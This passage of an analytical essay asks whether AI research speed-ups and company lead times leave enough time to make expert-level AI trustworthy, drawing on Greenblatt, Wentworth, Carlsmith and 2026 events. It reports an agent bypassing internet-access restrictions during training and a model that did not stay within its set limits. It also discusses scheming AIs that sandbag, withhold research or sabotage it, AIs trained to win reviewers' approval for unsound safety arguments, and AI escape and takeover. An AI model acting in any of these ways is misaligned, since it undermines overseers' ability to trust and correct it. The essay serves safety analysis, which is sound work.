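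A small problem can also stay hidden until late. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* gives the example of Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot, who built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769 after four years of work. He gave it no brakes, since earlier steam pumps had never needed any, and he allegedly crashed it into a wall. Brakes are not a deep scientific problem, but an inventor who would die in the first crash would have to think of them beforehand, and years of extra work on pumps might not have suggested them.

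If labour alone can't make an expert-level AI trustworthy, contained AI could still produce evidence of danger that persuades people to slow down. Greenblatt suggests AI labour could also help gain time or enhance human abilities, and Carlsmith mentions emulating human brains on computers. These would be different plans, though, and the second premise would be false.

### Research that looks good and is wrong

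Alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025) that people are more likely to die because early AI produces "slop", plausible but poor work, than because it schemes. In his scenario, a company asks its AI how to align a superintelligence and gets an answer that looks fine at first glance. Nobody can safely build a superintelligence to test the answer, so the company believes it, lets its AI improve itself and finds out too late that the problem was never solved.

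The obvious precautions might not help. If the researchers ask the AI to criticise its own proposal, it may give them reassuring arguments with subtle flaws, because finding arguments that sound good to those particular people is easier than solving the problem. Even if they examine the AI and correctly conclude that it isn't scheming, its answer could still be wrong.

Shlegeris accepted that Wentworth had described the main limitations of containment, but still thought stopping early AI from escaping or sabotaging research deserved a substantial share of safety work. Eight months later, Wentworth wrote that they had identified their central disagreement but had not debated it. He expects scheming in early AI to be unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

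Wentworth's example also involves a harder task than the premise requires, because the company in it asks early AI to solve alignment for superintelligence. One commenter, considering the easier task, thought people could make success much more likely without whole new research agendas. Another was less hopeful because the methods that would justify the most trust also seemed to raise the most open research questions.

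Wentworth anticipates a plan with intermediate steps, in which each generation of AI would have to get the next one to actually solve its share of the problem. An error at any step could spoil the rest. If each of five generations had a 90 per cent chance of succeeding, all five would succeed only 59 per cent of the time. The chance would be better if each generation were more reliable than the last, as Greenblatt hopes, but that depends on the quality of the first one, which people have to judge for themselves.

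### A measured failure and an argument for safety

Some kinds of safety research are easier to judge than others. Suppose a model agrees with users' false claims in 300 of 1,000 test conversations. An AI tries fifty changes to the model's training, and the best one reduces the number to 40. The company then runs 1,000 conversations that the AI has never seen, and the model agrees with false claims in 60 of them. The improvement is real, though slightly smaller than it first seemed. The company also has to test for side effects, but it doesn't need to understand why the change worked. The automated researchers that reduced ten kinds of misbehaviour did this kind of work.

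Now the company asks the AI whether the improved model is safe to put in charge of safety research. The AI gives a three-step argument that it is: the model behaved honestly in every test, a search of its internal workings found no sign of deception, and the tests resemble the real job closely enough for the results to carry over. Engineers can repeat the tests and the search, but they can't check the third step that way. The model could not have taken over during the tests and might be able to once it is in charge, so they can only reason about whether that difference matters.

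Training could make this worse. Suppose the AI writes 100 such arguments, of which 20 are sound. Reviewers accept 90 per cent of the sound ones and 30 per cent of the unsound ones, so they accept 42 arguments, of which 18 are sound. The company then trains the AI to write arguments that reviewers accept. The AI gets no better at finding sound arguments, but reviewers now accept 60 per cent of the unsound ones. The acceptance rate rises from 42 to 66 per cent, but still only 18 of the accepted arguments are sound, so the chance that an accepted argument is sound falls from 43 to 27 per cent.

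New test conversations would expose this kind of failure with the false claims, but the reviewers' opinion is the only measure of the safety arguments, so the company sees what looks like progress. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* points out that capability research is less vulnerable to this problem because companies can ultimately judge it by revenue.

Careful reviewers might not be enough to make the plan work, because their time is limited. A commenter on Lermen's post considered this a better objection than most of Lermen's own. Training an AI to do good research takes a lot of skilled labour to distinguish good work from work that only looks good, and checking the finished research takes more. The commenter guessed that AI would therefore be unlikely to speed up alignment research more than threefold, and might slow it down if reviewers missed mistakes. Another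 commenter expected better tools to make checking much faster, for instance by flagging passages where a model is probably making things up.

### How people could learn to judge the research

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. For some work, they only have to check whether a number improves, as with the false claims. In ordinary science, they also have to interpret experiments, but new results can prove them wrong. In what he calls conceptual research, which includes philosophy and forecasts about the distant future, they mostly have to think and argue, and they have a poor record of reaching agreement. He counts much of alignment research as ordinary science. Developers can run experiments on AI models quickly and look inside them, which biologists can rarely do with a brain. But a complete case for an AI's safety is at least partly conceptual, because someone has to combine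 all the evidence into a judgement about risk.

His plan is to automate the experimental part first and use it to improve people's judgement of the rest. AI could run huge numbers of experiments on methods of review. In one, researchers would keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data and see whether physicists from other fields could use the AI to reach the same results. In another, they would insert subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and measure whether people found more of them after hearing two AIs debate. The company in the example could plant mistakes and find that its reviewers accept 60 per cent of unsound arguments, but it would learn little about kinds of mistake that nobody had thought to plant.

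People can also judge research by how it came about. A manager who knows that an employee isn't hiding bugs only has to look for honest mistakes. Researchers could estimate how reliable an AI is on work they can't check by training it on easy problems and testing it on harder ones that they can still check.

A schemer could defeat this method by behaving well on everything people can check. It could also withhold its best research, so reviewers would have to look for what was missing as well as what was wrong. Carlsmith discusses a critic's related worry that AIs trained to win people's approval over long periods would produce good-looking work until they took over. Developers could never train against the takeover, because afterward there would be nobody to correct the AI.

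Under Carlsmith's plan, AI help could plausibly make expert-level AI trustworthy if the AI isn't scheming. If it is scheming, success depends much more on luck, because people would have to rule out deliberate sabotage in the same research they are using to judge whether the AI is trustworthy. Carlsmith thinks people have a real chance of automating alignment research safely, but that there are many ways to fail.

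### Why an AI scientist might not be enough

Barak sees AI's help as a reason to do more safety work now. He expects AI to make safety researchers much more productive, but thinks it would be a mistake to wait for an "AI scientist" to solve the problem. He thinks safety will come from many layers of protection, each catching some of the failures the others miss, rather than from a single brilliant idea, and that people have to build much of this protection before they can use what the AI scientist finds.

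He takes his examples from computer security. An AI that discovers software flaws is of limited use if companies have no way to send secure updates to their customers' machines. Even well-known flaws can persist for decades. By 1996, researchers knew of weaknesses in MD5, a method for checking that nobody has altered a file. Practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems still used MD5 as late as 2020.

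This seems right about putting research into practice, but it is a weaker objection to Greenblatt's version of the plan, which relies on a large amount of ordinary labour rather than a brilliant idea. A company could also have AI build some of the infrastructure. But AI couldn't do much to improve the company's monitoring or its records of how its models behave until the monitoring already worked and the records covered years.

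Barak also expects AI's abilities to develop so unevenly that powerful AI will be used throughout society, including in dangerous applications, before any AI is a superhuman safety researcher. He therefore objects to plans that use AI for safety first and for everything else later. He would rather companies always devote a fixed and sufficiently large share of their computing power to safety research, monitoring and other precautions.

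## Whether the time between the two levels is long enough and is spent on safety

The argument's third premise is that the time between the two levels is long enough to make expert-level AI trustworthy, and that developers will use it for this. A company could have useful AI that it can contain and a sound plan for the research, and still fail, because a rival might catch up before the work is done or the company might build a model it can't contain.

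### How long the work would take

The time a company would need follows from Redwood Research's example, described earlier, of three months of set-up and 30 years of research:

time needed = set-up + work remaining ÷ speed-up

In that example, a 3,000-fold research speed-up saves only a year compared with a thirtyfold one.

The saving is so small because speeding up only one part of a job leaves the time for the rest unchanged, a limit known in computer science as Amdahl's law. Without AI, the whole job in the example takes 30.25 years, including three months of set-up that AI doesn't shorten. A thirtyfold research speed-up makes the whole job 24 times as fast, and a 3,000-fold one makes it 116 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast AI could make it only 121 times as fast.

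Greenblatt and Shlegeris used the example to argue that companies may not need AI much stronger than the first transformatively useful models. But the same formula gives discouraging results for weaker AI. The table applies it to other speed-ups and amounts of work, always with three months of set-up. The results only show what follows from these assumptions and are not forecasts.

| Speed-up of research | 3 years of work | 10 years of work | 30 years of work |
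|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 15 months | 43 months | 123 months |
| 10x | 7 months | 15 months | 39 months |
| 30x | 4 months | 7 months | 15 months |
| 3,000x | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |

If 30 years of work remain, a company needs three and a quarter years with a tenfold speed-up and more than ten years with a threefold one. A speed-up of a few times is enough only if far less work remains. These figures are for speed-ups of the research itself. A 3x AI on Greenblatt's labour scale speeds up research less than threefold when computing power is short.

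The 30-year figure could be too high, because the goal in the example is very ambitious. A company that only has to make one deferable AI trustworthy should have less to do, especially if it follows Redwood Research's later recommendation to hand over to an AI only slightly above the minimum capability.

On the other hand, the part of the job that AI can't speed up may take longer than three months. Suppose that people spend a tenth of the 30 years checking results, and that AI can't make the checking faster. The job then takes just over four years if AI speeds up everything else thirtyfold, and about three and a quarter years if it speeds up everything else 3,000-fold. Better tools that halved the checking time would save 18 months, more than the company would save by switching to the far more powerful AI.

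### How long a careful developer can wait

If a company makes its AI more capable as fast as it can, its own progress limits the time it has between the two levels. Greenblatt and Shlegeris thought it reasonably likely that only six months or a year would then separate the first transformatively useful AI from the first uncontainable one, which they considered too short. They hoped that companies would stop before building uncontainable AI and keep using the AI they already had. A company that does this has until somebody else builds uncontainable AI.

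In 2024 they expected this lead time, meaning the lead of a small group of top developers over everyone else, to be one to three years by default. That lead is the relevant one only if every developer in the group is careful. If just one is careful, it can wait only until the next developer in the group catches up, which may be much sooner.

Evidence from 2026 suggests both kinds of lead are shorter than assumed. Epoch AI estimates that open models, which anyone can download and run, are about four months behind the best closed ones. In its August 2026 forecast, the AI Futures Project estimated that Chinese models were about seven months behind American ones on Epoch's capabilities index.

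Companies hold the top position only briefly. On 7 September, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first place on an index compiled by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Later that month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 overtook both. The next top model may come from the same company, but a developer that stopped improving its models would probably lose first place within weeks.

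This table shows how many years' worth of research a company could finish in different lead times if it spent the first three months on set-up:

| Lead time | 3x speed-up | 10x speed-up | 30x speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.3 years | 0.8 years | 2.5 years |
| 7 months | 1 year | 3.3 years | 10 years |
| 1 year | 2.3 years | 7.5 years | 22.5 years |
| 3 years | 8.3 years | 27.5 years | 82.5 years |

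A company with a four-month lead would spend most of it on set-up. If the company had finished the set-up beforehand, it could do four times as much research, as much as a seven-month lead would allow without that preparation. Preparation is therefore especially valuable to a company that expects a short lead.

These lags are only a rough guide to lead time. They compare models that outsiders can test, but companies also have unreleased models, including three that METR examined at Anthropic, so a company's real lead could be longer or shorter than its public one. A benchmark score also doesn't show how dangerous a model is or how well it does research.

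A rival with an equally good model might also have fewer computers to run it on. The AI Futures Project thinks 12 per cent is a reasonable guess for China's share of AI computing power, but is very unsure. A rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power could run about a tenth as many copies of the same model, so its research would be slower.

Lags can also change quickly once AI speeds up research. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead and doubles its pace for a year, while its rival keeps the old pace. The leader makes two years' worth of progress and the rival makes one, so the gap grows to 19 months of progress at the old pace. Public measures from before the acceleration would greatly understate the lead.

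Theft could have the opposite effect, because a thief with enough computers to run a copied model could wipe out a lead of any length. The AI Futures Project doesn't think OpenAI or Anthropic is secure against current AI agents, although the models themselves may be better protected than the companies overall. Some of the time a company spends on security therefore goes to protecting its lead.

### How fast AI might move from one level to the next

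Most of the AI Futures Project's detailed forecasts of how quickly AI will improve start from automated coding, a later point than transformatively useful AI. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines automated coding as the point at which AI is so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

The August forecast also allows a rough estimate of the time before that. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, guessed that AI was making programmers twice as fast and that the extra speed was doubling every five months. On this trend, programmers would be three times as fast after five months, five times after ten and nine times after fifteen. He guessed that automated coding would correspond to programmers being about 20 times as fast, which would happen 16 months after they were three times as fast.

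This estimate is for coding alone. AI speeds up coding more than the rest of research, so it will make programmers three times as fast before it becomes a 3x AI on Greenblatt's scale. The time from a 3x AI to automated coding would therefore be shorter than 16 months. In the project's full model, the doublings also get faster as AI approaches automated coding.

Eli Lifland gave the clearest published odds for the period after automated coding in the AI Futures Project's December 2025 forecast. He put the chance that superintelligence would follow within a year at 30 per cent, and within three years at 60 per cent. TED-AI would come sooner because it is closer to automated coding than superintelligence is. If superintelligence came two years after automated coding, for example, TED-AI would arrive between 16 months and just over three years after the threefold coding speed-up.

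The project's model gave lower odds with Lifland's settings, 26 per cent within a year and 43 per cent within three. He raised them mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. He also thought companies with vast amounts of AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer experiments.

In the fastest scenarios, each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes less time than the one before. Whether this happens depends mostly on research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions and learning from experiments. AI's taste gets better as it improves, but new ideas become harder to find. In the model's median case, the second effect is stronger, so with no further help from better coding or more computers, each doubling takes 20 per cent longer than the last. The doublings get faster in 38 per cent of simulations.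 In 17 per cent of simulations, each doubling takes less than 70 per cent as long as the last.

Whether each doubling takes more or less time than the one before makes a large difference after a few doublings. If the first takes six months and each of the next four takes 20 per cent longer than the one before, all five take about 45 months. If each takes 30 per cent less time instead, they take about 17 months. Real progress would probably be faster than in either calculation, since companies would also buy more computers.

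In August the project added the time it takes to train an AI with a newly discovered method, which was missing from its earlier model. This delay makes very fast progress after automated coding less likely. Another forecaster, Brendan Halstead, also allowed for obstacles that might be missing from the model, and gave a 25 per cent chance that they would stretch the time from automated coding to TED-AI to at least six months.

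The August forecast, which was still the latest on the AI Futures Project's site on 24 November, assumes that AI develops as fast as technically feasible, so it estimates how much time a company would have if it did not try to slow down. A company that wanted more time for safety could lengthen the interval.

Forecasts for the two milestones can also move without changing the time between them. Between December and April, Kokotajlo moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI moved earlier by about the same amount, a year and a half. They therefore expected the interval to start sooner but not to be noticeably shorter. A commenter on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* expected automated coding sooner than Lifland did and TED-AI later, which implies a longer interval than Lifland's.

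Greenblatt expects that AI able to beat everyone at any job will probably arrive within a year of fully automated research. He has also estimated that algorithms would improve enough in that first year for the same computers to do what would previously have taken 100,000 to a million times as much computing power.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he gave a 25 per cent chance that AI capable of roughly automating an AI company would exist within four years, and about 50 per cent within eight, though he said companies might not be using it fully. A company with such AI would still have to decide whether to give it the computers and the freedom to improve itself.

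Dwarkesh Patel, who debated the subject with Greenblatt on the Dwarkesh Podcast, has been more sceptical. He had long expected limited supplies of computing power and of data from human experts to slow AI down considerably, because he thinks such data is behind most of today's progress. If he is right, a company that automated its research might still have to wait for people to teach its AI about medicine or law. It might then have years to work with AI that was excellent at research but well short of TEDAI.

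Forethought, by contrast, thinks a software-driven explosion could happen within months. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated how fast this might go mainly from past gains in how efficiently AI learns to reach the same performance. The AI Futures Project prefers to look at research taste because it expects better taste to be the main cause of such an explosion.

There is some reason to think that limited computing power would slow a software explosion. Greenblatt himself thinks that computing power for experiments may have been the main driver of better algorithms in recent years. Companies have added computers faster than staff, and extra staff help less because the work is hard to divide. If so, past progress came largely from growth in computing power, which a software explosion would have to do without. But AI labour, unlike extra staff, can work faster as well as in greater numbers.

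In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 18 forecasters about the chance of AI progress accelerating. They measured progress by effective compute, which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. The forecasters estimated how likely it was that, at some point before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20 per cent among the eight AI forecasting experts and 8 per cent among the ten superforecasters, who have an outstanding record of predicting events in general.

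If AI progress became three times as fast, a three-year gap between two levels of capability would shrink to one year. Most of the forecasters thought such an acceleration was unlikely by 2029. When they assumed that AI was already outperforming people on month-long, open-ended research projects, the superforecasters raised their median probability to 18 per cent, while the experts' stayed at about 20 per cent. The experts thought the acceleration was more likely than not if a panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers.

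The survey was small, and METR called its results only suggestive. The participants also answered before METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled in a year. That estimate covers only one company, uses a different measure, and falls short of a threefold increase, but it would probably have led some participants to give higher numbers. The interval between the two levels could still last several years. There is also a substantial chance that it lasts less than one, and a company that assumed it had several years would be unprepared for that.

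### What a company could achieve with 5 per cent

A company might have a year between the two levels and spend most of it making its AI more capable. Greenblatt considers a company that devotes 5 per cent of its resources to reducing the risk of an AI takeover, beyond any safety work it does for commercial reasons. This share includes employees' time at first, but AI eventually does nearly all of the work.

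Greenblatt offered what he called "one really stupid guess" about how much work would be enough once the company's AI is deferable. Under this guess, if AI does the equivalent of 20 years of safety research before the company's best models are three standard deviations more capable than the first deferable AI, the company has a way of aligning AI that keeps working as AI improves. If the research takes longer, AI takes over. He said this guess was somewhat more pessimistic than his real view.

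The 20 years are serial, meaning each step can build on the results of earlier ones. Greenblatt imagined more than 100,000 copies working at once. In a month at human speed, 100,000 copies would do over 8,000 years' worth of labour, but only one month of serial research. To do 20 serial years of research, they would need about five months at 50 times human speed, or a year at 20 times.

The company's other spending matters because it affects how much time the safety researchers have. If spending 95 per cent of its resources on capability raised capability by three standard deviations in four months, safety researchers working at 50 times human speed would finish a little under a month too late. If the company instead split its resources equally between capability and safety, and capability research slowed in proportion, the same rise would take between seven and eight months, and the safety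 researchers would finish with more than two months to spare.

In this example, the company gains more from slowing its capability research than from having ten times as many copies working on safety. Extra copies may help with work they can divide among themselves, but they don't make each one think faster. The company also needs a lead long enough to cover the delay. If a careless rival is only four months behind and continues at full speed, moving resources to safety may not be enough.

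Joe Rogero thinks 5 per cent is a fairly accurate estimate of the share of effort that companies now put into alignment, and that it is far too little. If alignment is at least as hard as making AI more capable, he expects a company that puts 95 per cent of its effort into capability to end up with AI that is highly capable and misaligned. He also suspects that alignment is much harder than capability. He expects the additional alignment work that companies do for commercial reasons to contribute practically nothing.

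In his guess, Greenblatt allows for the possibility that a shortage of computing power holds back capability research more than safety research. Safety research could then advance on a small share of the budget while much of the extra spending on capability was wasted. Rogero doesn't think this would be enough. He argues that the difference would have to be several orders of magnitude to make up for both safety research's smaller budget and its harder problem.

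His comparison of the two shares is most convincing if safety research has to keep up with every increase in capability. Greenblatt's guess is about a fixed amount of work, after which the AI in charge can keep its successors aligned. In that case, a company could spend 19 times as much on capability as on safety and still succeed if it finished the safety work in time. But Greenblatt admits that the 20 years is a guess, so it doesn't show that 5 per cent is enough.

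Rogero could understand a plan to devote 95 per cent of an automated laboratory's effort to safety and 5 per cent to capability, though he would still think it horribly ill-advised. His more basic objection is that any AI workforce able to solve alignment could probably also defeat humanity. If he is right, dividing the effort differently would not fix the plan.

### What companies did with their time in 2026

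The events of 2026 provide some evidence about whether companies would give up progress for safety. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks as part of its response to the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

These pauses show that a leading company can stop part of its work at short notice, even in a close race, but they were much shorter than the safety research might take. If OpenAI had used a threefold research speed-up entirely for safety during its two-week pause, it would have done six weeks' worth of research. Repairing safeguards after an incident is also part of what Greenblatt and Shlegeris call set-up, for which they allowed three months.

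OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in a training run bypassed restrictions on its internet access. It said it would pause all other training, testing and use of tools by its most capable models, and would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. A pause that lasts until a company meets a safety condition is closer to what the third premise requires than one that lasts a fixed two weeks. How much time it provides for safety depends on how demanding the condition is, which OpenAI decided for itself.

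OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its set limits in internal tests. Delaying a release protects the public from that model but doesn't necessarily lengthen the time between the two levels, because the company can still use the model internally to develop the next one.

Anthropic had promised in its safety policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in February that a new version had dropped this promise, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

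A reasonable argument for the change is that if a careful company stops while a careless one is right behind it, the careless company may soon have the most capable AI, and the world may be no safer. But when several companies are within weeks of one another, none has a significant lead. If they all followed Anthropic's rule, none would have to pause, even if every one had inadequate safeguards and would prefer that they all stop.

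In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "an extra year or two" and proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators.

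Outside evaluators could report whether a company was neglecting safety, but they would not slow development. Coordination on pace would, but it depends on companies that had not yet agreed to it. METR's study of Anthropic covered the weeks before and after the essay and found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. This suggests that Anthropic would not slow down much by itself. Amodei's proposal could still be sincere, since he was asking for a slowdown that competitors would share.

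Governments could impose a delay that companies would not choose. Greenblatt and Shlegeris thought in 2024 that political support would be only somewhat harder to turn into delay than into money or computing power. If AI helped win that support, as they suggested, some of the work in the first few months would go toward gaining more time.

The value of an extra year or two depends greatly on when it comes. If the set-up is complete and a company uses the whole period for safety, two years are worth six years of research at a threefold speed-up, 20 at tenfold and 60 at thirtyfold. A company that can make only one long pause would therefore get more research done by waiting until its AI is more capable. But it would also be closer to AI that it can't contain, and might not be able to tell from its tests how close. It would need its safeguards and research plans ready, and would have to pause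 just as its AI was becoming most valuable to it.
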